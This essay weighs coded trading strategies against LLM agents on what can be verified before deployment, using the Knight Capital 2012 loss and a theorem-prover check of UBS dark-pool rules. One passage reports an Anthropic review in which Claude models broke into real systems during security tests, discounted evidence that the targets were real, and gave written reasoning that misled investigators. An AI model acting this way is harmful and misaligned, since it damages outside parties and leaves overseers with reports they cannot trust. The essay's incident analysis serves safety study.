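# Coded strategies and language-model judgment: what can be verified before an automated agent is deployed

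## What it means to specify a strategy

An automated agent is software that acts for a person or a firm without anyone approving each step. Banks and investment firms have long used such agents to place orders in financial markets, and most follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. More recently, firms and researchers have begun to build agents on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The operator of an LLM agent describes the task in ordinary language, and the model selects the actions. Both kinds of agent can sell shares or make payments, but they differ in how much anyone can establish about their behaviour before deployment.

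An operator would want to know an agent's strategy in advance, and game theory defines that term precisely. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a player's strategy as a function that assigns an action to every history after which it is that player's turn to move. A history is the sequence of all actions so far. The usual word for a strategy in machine learning is "policy".

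A strategy must specify an action after every history in which it is the player's turn to move, including histories that her own earlier choices rule out. In one of Osborne's games, player 1 opens with C or D, and D ends the game. After C, player 2 chooses E or F, and after E, player 1 chooses G or H. A player who plans to open with D doesn't expect to choose between G and H, but her strategy must still specify which she would choose. Osborne admits that this is an odd use of the word "strategy" and suggests reading it as a plan to play D, but to continue with G if she plays C by mistake and player 2 chooses E. Planning for mistakes matters a good deal in software, because connections drop and programs restart halfway through a job. Osborne also points out that an agent who knows the player's strategy has enough information to carry out her wishes, whatever the other players do.

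There are usually far too many histories to list an action for each, but people can write a short rule that generates the actions. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, use simple machines for this, each with a set of states, an action for each state, and a table giving the next state after each outcome. One of their machines plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose again and again between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). It starts with C, switches to D once the other player cooperates, and returns to C only when the other player defects. Its two states are enough to determine its move after infinitely many possible histories. A machine with finitely many states cannot play every strategy. For example, it cannot cooperate only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because its actions eventually repeat in a cycle if it receives the same input every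 round.

An explicit policy is a strategy written in code or formulas from which a reader can work out the behaviour. An implicit policy exists only as the behaviour of a trained model under a given prompt. LLM agents have implicit policies, since no one has written down how they will act in each situation. An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the network predicts text well. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The prompt is the text that the model starts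 from, including the operator's instructions. To turn the model into an agent, a developer adds tools, such as a function that sends an order, and software that runs a tool whenever the model outputs a call to it and feeds the result back as more text. With sampling switched on, the resulting policy gives a set of probabilities over actions for each history.

### Selling 10,000 shares

Suppose an investor wants an agent to sell 10,000 shares. In any minute, the agent may sell at most 10% of the number of shares the whole market traded in the previous minute, and it may never sell below $49.50.

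This is an ordinary job for a trading algorithm, which splits a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, studied 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to four widely used algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The algorithms split them into more than 300 million child orders. The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes. Clients could set the same two constraints as in the example, a limit price and a maximum share of the market's volume.

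A rule for the job fits in a few lines:

```
sold = 0
every minute:
    cap  = last_minute_volume // 10      # 10%, rounded down
    room = 10000 - sold
    if best_bid >= 49.50:
        q = min(cap, room)
    else:
        q = 0
    send_sell_order(q, limit=49.50)
    sold = sold + q
```

Here `best_bid` is the highest price that any buyer is offering, and the limit attached to the order tells the exchange not to fill it below $49.50, in case the price drops while the order is on its way. An order for zero shares does nothing. Three minutes of trading might go like this:

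| Minute | Volume in the minute before | Best bid | Cap | Room | Shares sent | Sold so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,000 | $49.80 | 4,200 | 10,000 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 65,000 | $49.46 | 6,500 | 5,800 | 0 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 71,000 | $49.62 | 7,100 | 5,800 | 5,800 | 10,000 |

The volume cap determines the order in minute 1, the price floor in minute 2 and the remaining quantity in minute 3. From minute 4 on, `room` is zero and the program sends no more orders.

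That is one run on invented numbers. To show that total sales never exceed 10,000 on any run, assume for now that every order fills completely, so that `sold` equals the number of shares actually sold. Write S for the value of `sold` at the start of some minute. The proof is by induction:

- At the start of the first minute S = 0, which is at most 10,000.
- Suppose that S ≤ 10,000 at the start of some minute. If the price is high enough, q is the smaller of `cap` and 10,000 − S, so q ≤ 10,000 − S and the new total S + q is at most 10,000. If the price is too low, q = 0 and the total stays at S, which was at most 10,000 by assumption.

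So the bound holds at the start of every minute the program runs. Computer scientists call this an invariant, a property that holds in every state a system can reach. The argument doesn't depend on particular prices or volumes, so it applies during a market crash as well as during quiet trading.

The assumption about fills matters, though, because many child orders go unexecuted, as Beason and Wahal stress. If some of the orders in the example fail to fill, the program as written still counts them as sold, so it stops early and sells too little, but the bound holds. The obvious repair is to count only confirmed sales, but that breaks the bound. Say that the 4,200 shares from minute 1 are still waiting for a buyer in minute 3. Then `sold` is still zero, the program sends another 7,100, and if both orders fill, the investor has sold 11,300 shares. A correct version has to keep sold shares plus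 open orders at or below 10,000, and someone has to prove that instead. The proof also assumes that only one copy of the program is running. A failure of this kind of share count hit the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.

### The same order in prose

An LLM agent could instead be given the job in a prompt: "Sell 10,000 shares of this stock today. In any minute, sell at most 10% of the volume of the minute before. Never sell below $49.50." Each minute the agent receives the latest volume and best bid, and it can call the same order function.

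The proof does not carry over to the LLM agent, although a good current model will probably make no mistakes here because the arithmetic is easy. The starting point still holds, since the agent has sold nothing before the first minute, but the next step fails. That step relied on q being the smaller of two numbers, one of them 10,000 − S, because a line of the program defines q that way. In the LLM agent, q is whatever number appears in the model's output. The prompt contains an instruction to keep that number within the limit, but no step in the computation of the output enforces it.

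Other steps of the argument also fail for the LLM agent. Two cases covered everything the program could do, because it had two branches and sent one order a minute. The LLM agent could send two orders in one minute, cancel one, or order a different stock. The program updated `sold` by exactly q, but an agent that keeps its tally in the running text has to get the sum right each time. A developer can restore this step by having the order tool report the total. The same argument applied to every minute because the program's choice depended on only three numbers, whereas the LLM's choice depends on the whole text so far, which is different every minute of every day.

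The remaining way to check the agent is to test it. Suppose it runs for 1,000 simulated days without once selling too much. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% a day would still do this about one time in twenty, so the test supports a claim like "the failure rate is probably below 0.3% a day", and only for days that resemble the simulated ones. That is good enough for many uses, but it is a weaker claim than the one proved for the program in two short steps of induction.

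### Five kinds of evidence

A written strategy makes five kinds of evidence available before and after deployment: proof over all inputs, reading the logic, replay, backtests and comparison of versions. An LLM agent loses some of these more than others.

Reading a strategy takes less work than the other ways of checking it. A reviewer of the share-selling program can find the line that enforces each limit, and can also ask Osborne's question about histories that should never occur. If `sold` were 10,300, `room` would be −300, and the program would send an order to sell −300 shares, which a broker's system might reject or treat as a purchase. The induction shows that the program never reaches this state on its own, but a colleague selling from the same account could cause it if `sold` came from the account's records, so the reviewer knows to add a check. (Rivals can read code too, and some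 theorists study programs that condition their moves on each other's code.) A reviewer of an LLM agent can read the prompt, which records what the operator wants, but has to run experiments to find out what the agent will do with a total of 10,300.

Replay means running a past decision again on the same inputs to see whether the same action results. Given a volume of 65,000, a bid of $49.46 and 4,200 shares sold, the program returns an order of zero every time. An LLM's output can vary because it is sampled, and it often still varies at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open Qwen model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and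 eight in "New York City".

The cause lies in the server. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions can change a sum slightly, and servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size affects that order. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some tuning. An LLM agent's action can therefore be replayed if someone controls the server and has kept the exact model and the full record of inputs. Replay does not show which feature of the inputs led to the action, whereas anyone reading the program can see at once that the bid was four cents too low.

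A backtest runs a strategy on past market data to estimate how it would have performed. Both kinds of agent can be backtested, but even for code the result is only an estimate, because recorded prices do not reflect the effect of the orders the strategy would have sent. Beason and Wahal found that in the ten seconds after a child order priced to trade at once, quotes moved by 2.03 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about a cent on a $49.50 share. Even orders that waited for a buyer or seller moved quotes by 0.84 basis points.

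Comparing versions matters whenever someone changes a working system. Suppose a programmer replaces `// 10` with `// 20`, which lowers the cap to 5% of volume. A file comparison shows one altered character. The proof that sales stay within 10,000 does not depend on the size of the cap, so it still holds, and running both versions on the same days will show the first minute in which their orders differ. By contrast, a reworded sentence in a prompt or a new set of weights from the model's supplier could alter the agent's action in any situation, and the only way to find out where is to run both versions on many situations and compare.

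### Weights as an exact function

A neural network can also meet Osborne's definition of a strategy. If the weights, the prompt and the order of the additions are fixed and the temperature is zero, the network assigns exactly one output to every input. The file of weights then specifies the strategy exactly, so one could object to treating it as less explicit than ten lines of code.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that a network's weights describe it completely but deny that having this description amounts to understanding the network. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network can take fewer than 100 lines, and they understand it well enough to teach it. But the trained network has millions of weights, and no one they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They attribute the difference to compressibility.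 Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play, whereas no one knows a compact way to write down the value of a position in Go.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, turns this idea into a definition. Seiller argues that a network's complete list of matrices, even if one calls it an algorithm, is not informative in the way an algorithm should be, because an algorithm is also meant to be a description that people can grasp and pass on. A program therefore has a succinct algorithm only if it implements some description much shorter than itself. For a program of size n, the description's size must be at most f(n), where f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. The share of programs of size n with such a description also tends to zero.

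There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^501 strings of 500 bits or less. If each short string describes one long string, fewer than one in 2^499 of the long strings has a description no more than half as long as itself.

This theorem is about programs in general, and trained networks are not a random sample of programs. Training might well favour networks with short descriptions that nobody has found yet. Whether people can find these descriptions is an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes from very small networks.

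In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) report the most encouraging result. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. The crude method is to run a network on every possible input, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. But the team had also worked out how the networks did the task. Each network gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies whichever gets the most weight. A proof that used part of this explanation needed only about 2^25 operations, around four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied more on the explanation took only about 2^21 operations, but their guarantees fell to 70%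 or less because the explanation was slightly wrong in many places and a proof has to assume that all the errors combine in the worst possible way.

So it is possible to prove things about weights, and understanding the mechanism better makes the proofs shorter, but the size of LLMs is an obstacle. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, the largest network that the researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into another, which has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, without managing to understand it. LLMs have billions of weights, and we lack a description of them short enough to reason from. The share-selling program is such a description, and the proof about it relied on the one line that defines q.

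### What Rice's theorem rules out

The opposite objection is that this gives code too much credit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.

No checker can decide, for every possible trading program, whether it will break a limit on share sales. For any program M, we can write a trader that first runs M to the end and then sells 10,001 shares, one more than a limit of 10,000 allows. This trader breaks the limit if and only if M eventually stops. A checker that could judge every possible trader could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

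The theorem does not rule out checking an LLM whose prompts and answers are limited to a fixed length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so one could in principle try them all, as Gross and colleagues did with their four numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as in the induction. The theorem also allows automatic checkers that err on one side only, accepting a program when they find a proof and rejecting the rest, including some that are safe. Programmers who want their work to pass avoid loops that might never end and keep few variables. The proof for the share-selling program is short because the program performs only a handful of operations each minute and carries one number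 over to the next. A trading system of several hundred thousand lines is also code, but it may contain parts about which nobody has managed to prove anything.

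## Knight Capital, 2012: a coding error that could be traced

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its order router traded hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In October 2013, Knight settled with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying its findings. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the most detailed public account of what went wrong.

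### How an unused function came back

The router, called SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares as child orders filled and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router, where an order could still activate it.

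In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code because another application needed it. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. It could still send child orders, but it no longer had the count that made it stop. The share-selling program would break in the same way if someone moved the line `sold = sold + q` out of the loop. The proof of the sales limit depends on that line, and `room` would stay at 10,000.

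The defect was harmless as long as no order activated Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange planned to start on August 1. The programmers meant this code to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" would now send the order to the new code, but on any server that still had the old code, it would start Power Peg.

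Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, early orders for pre-market trading triggered e-mails to staff from an internal system. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. The failed installation had caused the error, so staff could have used the e-mails to find the problem almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

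When trading began, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the eighth server sent a child order, which filled, but it had no working count of the shares filled, so it kept sending more. A different part of Knight's system recorded that the parent order was full, but SMARS never received that information.

The eighth server and the other servers processed 212 parent orders this way. In about 45 minutes they produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That averages roughly 19,000 executions per parent order and nearly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by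 over 10%. A firm that pushes prices up by buying this much will usually sell the shares for less than it paid, and a firm that pushes prices down by selling this much will usually pay more to buy the shares back.

While the router kept trading, Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. As a result, new orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

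Within a week, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors. Its parent company, Knight Capital Group (2012), announced the investment and said the loss had caused a liquidity crisis that could have threatened its ability to keep operating.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule covering this kind of accident, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, and most of its requirements took effect in July 2011. Brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a pre-set credit or capital limit, that break price or size limits, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

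The checks must run before an order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced the rule, illustrates why with a runaway algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Knight had controls on orders before they entered SMARS but few on the orders SMARS sent out. The SEC singled out the lack of any comparison between the two. If a router buys 200 shares for a parent order of 100, a program can detect the error without identifying its cause. European regulators later addressed this risk with limits on cumulative child orders. SMARS had a price cap that kept child orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but the cap did not cover these 212 orders because they arrived before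 the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

The capital limits were not connected to the router either. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order went into a holding account with a position limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at the morning's average pace they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight's main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it. It displayed positions but not their limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources.

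The SEC derived the requirements for second reviewers and incident plans, which the text of the rule does not mention, from the broker's general duty to manage the risks of its market access. It faulted Knight for having no procedure to check newly installed code and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, compares some of these findings to Regulation SCI, a separate rule on trading systems that the SEC had proposed in March 2013 but not yet adopted.

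Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first enforcement action under the rule.

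### Correct code on seven servers

Explicit code did not prevent the loss. As far as the public record shows, the new code was fine, since seven servers processed their orders correctly with it. A reviewer could have read every line of it, or even proved that it never oversold, and Knight would still have lost the money, because the eighth server was running different code that neither the review nor the proof would have covered.

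Knight could have found the difference quickly by comparing the files on the eight servers, and a test of Power Peg in 2005 would have revealed that it no longer stopped. Code makes such checks easy, but someone has to run them. The code was also little help during the emergency. The technicians had to guess which part was at fault, and their repair failed because they guessed wrong.

*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a 2013 Kitchen Soap post by a web engineer, argues against explaining the accident by listing what people failed to do, because such lists come from hindsight and don't explain why people's choices made sense at the time. The SEC's job was to establish which rules Knight had broken, and nobody published an account of the trade-offs its engineers faced. Electronic trading had no separate body to investigate accidents, as aviation does.

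This is a fair objection to treating a missing second reviewer as the explanation. It is weaker against the missing controls on outgoing orders. In 2010, almost two years before the Knight failure, the SEC had described a router sending repetitive orders, so the value of a check that stops one was clear without hindsight. Whatever the engineers were thinking, the flag started Power Peg, and Power Peg had no working counter, so the objection does not affect the technical account.

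### Finding the cause

Outsiders with only the trading data came close to the right explanation but did not find it. International Business Times reported in August 2012 that the market technology firm Nanex saw a program that kept buying at the higher price sellers were asking and then selling at the lower price buyers were offering. In shares of the power company Exelon, it did this about 40 times a second and lost around 15 cents on each pair of trades. Nanex concluded that Knight had accidentally released a program for testing its software, and that such a program did not need to track its position.

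Nanex correctly inferred that something was trading without keeping proper count, but misidentified it. By mid-August, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that a flawed upgrade had set off an older trading system, according to Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software*. The SEC later identified the specific counter, flag and server involved. Anyone with the old code could test the SEC's account by sending the code an order with the flag set to "yes" and checking whether the code stopped.

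A cause this specific can also be removed, because a flag cannot start Power Peg on a server that no longer contains it. The day after the accident, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had removed the software responsible from its systems.

One drawback of tracing an error to its exact cause is that a firm can fix that fault and stop there. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow. Ten months later Knight's order router, SMARS, failed for a different reason.

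### If a language model had sent the orders

Regulators may soon have to conduct the same kind of investigation into an LLM agent. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC in June 2026 for its views on AI agents that trade through retail brokerages. The Market Access Rule would probably apply to such an agent's orders. SEC staff wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers all orders, whether entered by hand or generated by a computer. A check that compares shares bought with shares requested would work just as well on an LLM's orders.

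Suppose an LLM agent had been doing the router's job and had bought far too many shares. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need, including the prompts, everything the agent's tools returned, its written reasoning, its actions, the exact model version, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. The investigator might also need access to the model to run it again. Some of this could be gone by the time anyone asked for it. Ezell and colleagues noted that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that its agreements with some customers meant it kept nothing. The SEC's order on Knight came out more than 14 months after the accident.

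With complete records, some causes would be as easy to identify as Power Peg. A technician might have left an old prompt on one of eight servers, or the tool that reports completed trades might have stopped working. It would be harder to explain why the model sent another order after the tool had correctly reported that the original order had been filled, because no line of code would explain that decision.

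*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes traditional programs as raising an error at the point of failure, whereas an LLM agent can fail silently and the damage may surface only several steps later. Knight is a counterexample to the claim about traditional programs. Power Peg kept sending orders without crashing because it was doing exactly what its code specified. The advantage of code in this case was that people could trace the damage back to the fault.

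Finding the step that caused a failure in an LLM agent's transcript is difficult even for strong models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of failed tasks and asked for the earliest step that had caused the failure. Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, found it 43% to 52% of the time in transcripts that averaged 9 steps, and 25% to 39% of the time in transcripts that averaged 29 steps.

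Access to a model's internals can help an investigator find the right step. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of small open models. On the shorter transcripts, the classifier for one Qwen model picked the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. But an investigator who finds the step still has to explain why the agent took it.

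An agent's written reasoning can mislead people trying to explain its actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In its first report, in July, Anthropic accepted the models' stated belief that their targets were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

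Anthropic had far more access than an outside regulator would normally get. For the most serious incident, its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also studied the model's activations and searched its training data but could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

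They did know about the configuration error, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. That error had a specific fix, as Power Peg did. For the model's behaviour, Anthropic could only measure whether later models did better. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably account for some of the improvement.

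## UBS, 2015: checking a trading venue's rules with a theorem prover

The investigators of the Knight accident traced a loss back to the code that caused it. With a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, people can check a set of written rules before anything has gone wrong. They can use it to look for a case in which the rules break some requirement, or to prove that no such case exists.

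In 2015, Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore, the founders of a London start-up, tried using a theorem prover to check the rules of a stock-trading venue that belonged to the Swiss bank UBS. The SEC had penalised UBS over the same venue in January of that year.

### Why the SEC penalised UBS

The venue was a dark pool, a private market that does not show its orders to the public. According to Courthouse News, dark pools let large traders move investments without the market knowing. If everyone could see an order to sell a million shares, the price would probably drop before the seller had finished.

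UBS's dark pool generally ranked orders by price and then by time of arrival. US rules forbid venues from accepting orders priced in fractions of a cent for shares worth $1 or more, because such orders would let traders jump the queue by offering a trivial amount more. The SEC (2015) found that UBS had accepted hundreds of millions of these orders between 2008 and 2011.

Some of them came from an order type called PrimaryPegPlus, which let a trader set a bid at the current best bid plus a percentage of the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best offer). In an example from UBS's user manual, the best bid is $50.00 and the best offer is $50.02, so the spread is two cents and a bid with 10% added is $50.002. That order trades ahead of everyone bidding $50.00, for an extra 20 cents per 100 shares. UBS pitched the order type almost exclusively to high-frequency traders and market makers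 (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell), and never mentioned it to about eight of its roughly 35 existing subscribers.

Most of the other sub-penny orders came from a coding error. Traders may peg an order to the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, even if the midpoint falls on half a cent. UBS's order router calculated the midpoint itself and sent it as an explicit price, which is illegal when the price includes half a cent. UBS fixed this within weeks of discovering it in May 2010. An older platform for trading algorithms had a similar defect. A compliance officer asked for a remedy in March 2010, but UBS preferred to wait for the platform's replacement, and the orders continued until at least September.

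The SEC also objected to a hidden restriction. From March 2010, orders from UBS's own trading algorithms could be blocked from trading with firms that UBS had labelled "non-natural", mainly market makers and high-frequency traders. Some of these firms did not know about the label. UBS did not tell all subscribers about the restriction until July 2012.

UBS settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid just under $14.5 million. The SEC said the $12 million penalty included in that sum was its largest against a venue of this type.

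### From a filing to a program

Operators of dark pools describe their rules to the SEC in Form ATS. These forms were confidential at the time, but UBS had posted its June 2015 filing on its website. In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) translated the filing into about 800 lines of code. They did not consult UBS, and they warned that the filing was ambiguous and that their version might differ from what UBS intended. The study won an innovation contest that UBS ran.

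They used Imandra, a theorem prover sold by their company, which was then called Aesthetic Integration and is now also called Imandra. Users write a model in a restricted form of the programming language OCaml, in which every function must finish and none may change anything outside itself. They can run the model like any other program, and they can also use Imandra to analyze it mathematically. Writing such a model exposes gaps that are easy to miss in prose. For example, Imandra does not accept the UBS model as complete until it includes a pricing rule for each of the venue's five order types.

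The user then states a requirement as a function that returns true or false. Imandra tries to prove that the function returns true for every possible input. If the requirement fails, Imandra can produce a counterexample, which is a set of inputs for which the function returns false. The user can then run the model on those inputs.

### Turning legal requirements into properties

Ignatovich and Passmore stated four properties, two of them taken from the SEC's complaints. The property for sub-penny pricing requires that, whatever state the venue starts in, no order left in its book has a sub-penny price once the venue has processed all waiting messages and made all possible trades.

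The exact wording of this property matters because of the midpoint exception. Banning every sub-penny price would reject lawful pegged orders, while exempting every order priced at the midpoint would have allowed UBS's router error. The case study leaves the exact wording to regulators and the industry.

The property for hidden restrictions compares two situations that agree on every restriction listed in the filing but may differ in other ways. It requires that the best buy and sell orders trade in both situations or in neither. Suppose a buy order from a UBS algorithm meets the same sell order twice, and the seller is labeled "non-natural" only the second time. If the orders trade only the first time, the label must have blocked the second trade, and the filing has left out a restriction.

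The case study reports neither a proof nor a counterexample for these two properties. In a letter to the SEC that November, Aesthetic Integration (2015) wrote that the study had demonstrated how to detect both issues automatically. More accurately, the study showed how to state them. UBS had withdrawn PrimaryPegPlus in 2011, so a model of the 2015 filing could not have contained it.

The third property was that if two orders arrive together, have the same size and face the same restrictions on whom they may trade with, the one with the better price should trade first. Imandra found a counterexample involving an option that clients could choose. Suppose the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.10, so the midpoint is $10.05. One client pegs a buy order to the midpoint but will pay no more than $10.03, and uses the option to ask UBS not to execute the order below the midpoint. Another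 client bids $10.02. When a seller willing to accept $10.02 arrives, the second client gets the trade despite bidding less.

The property was too strict, and someone would have to add an exception and run the check again. The venue was hardly at fault, since the first client asked for this and the filing described the option. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects*, Passmore (2017) reports a similar experience with a model of the Swiss stock exchange SIX. He set out to prove that a client's identity never affects prices, but a counterexample refuted his first version of the property, and he had to revise it before the proof went through.

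### Three orders that outrank each other

Only the fourth property, transitivity, revealed a real problem in the filing. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A also ranks above C, as when people are ranked by height. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock loses to paper.

UBS's filing distinguished firm orders from conditional indications, which express an interest in trading and lead to an invitation from the venue. Ignatovich and Passmore read its priority rules roughly as follows:

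```
to rank order X against order Y:
    if their prices differ:         the better price wins
    else if both are conditional:   the larger order wins
    else if their times differ:     the earlier order wins
    else:                           a firm order beats a conditional one
```

Each line looks reasonable, but consider three buy orders at the same price:

| Order | Type | Shares | Arrival |
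|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 500 | 10:01 |
| B | Conditional | 8,000 | 10:02 |
| C | Conditional | 2,000 | 10:00 |

A ranks above B because A arrived earlier. B ranks above C because both are conditional and B is larger. But C ranks above A because C arrived earlier, and size does not count when one of the orders is firm.

These three orders can be queued in six ways, and each way puts some order behind one that it outranks. If a seller arrives with 500 shares, the rules do not determine which buyer comes first, because each buyer's order is outranked by another.

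A computer asked to sort these orders will still produce a queue. One common method takes the orders one at a time, compares each with the last order in the queue, and moves it forward only if it ranks higher. The sequences A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would all come out unchanged, so any of the three orders could end up in front. A client's place would depend on how the computer happened to store the orders, and nobody could predict it from the published rules.

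Imandra found the problem within two seconds of being given the code. In its counterexample, the firm order and the larger conditional indication arrived at the same moment, so the last rule determined which had priority. The cycle was otherwise the same.

In a notebook on its website, Imandra reruns the check in 0.042 seconds. The first counterexample has a best bid of $2,439 and a best offer of minus $2,437, which no market would show. After the user adds conditions such as positive prices, Imandra finds a second counterexample, in which one of the orders has no shares left to trade and so would no longer be in a real queue. A person has to judge whether a counterexample reveals a fault or only a missing assumption. The three orders in the table produce this fault without any strange values.

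Ignatovich and Passmore found that the priority rules in UBS's filing, as they read them, do not define a consistent ranking. They had no access to UBS's software and did not show that it had ever ranked a client's order incorrectly. The software may have followed a rule that was missing from the filing, such as keeping firm and conditional orders in separate queues and comparing only the order at the front of each. In that case the filing was incomplete, which would also be a problem because regulators and clients relied on it.

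### Why a proof covers cases that tests miss

Imandra can check all of the infinitely many possible sets of three orders because the ranking only compares numbers and has few branches. It passes the problem to Z3, a solver that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Here, Z3 searches for orders A, B and C where A ranks above B and B above C, but A does not rank above C.

Each route through the rules turns this request into a short list of inequalities. If A is firm, B and C are conditional and all prices are equal, then A must arrive no later than B, B must be larger than C, and C must arrive strictly before A. A wins any tie in time because it is the firm order, so it may arrive at the same moment as B but not at the same moment as C. These conditions don't conflict, so the solver can find numbers that satisfy them and return a counterexample.

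For three firm orders with different arrival times, the list requires A to arrive before B, B before C, and C before A. No three times satisfy these conditions, so the solver can rule out the route without trying specific times. If every route leads to a contradiction, the property holds for all inputs.

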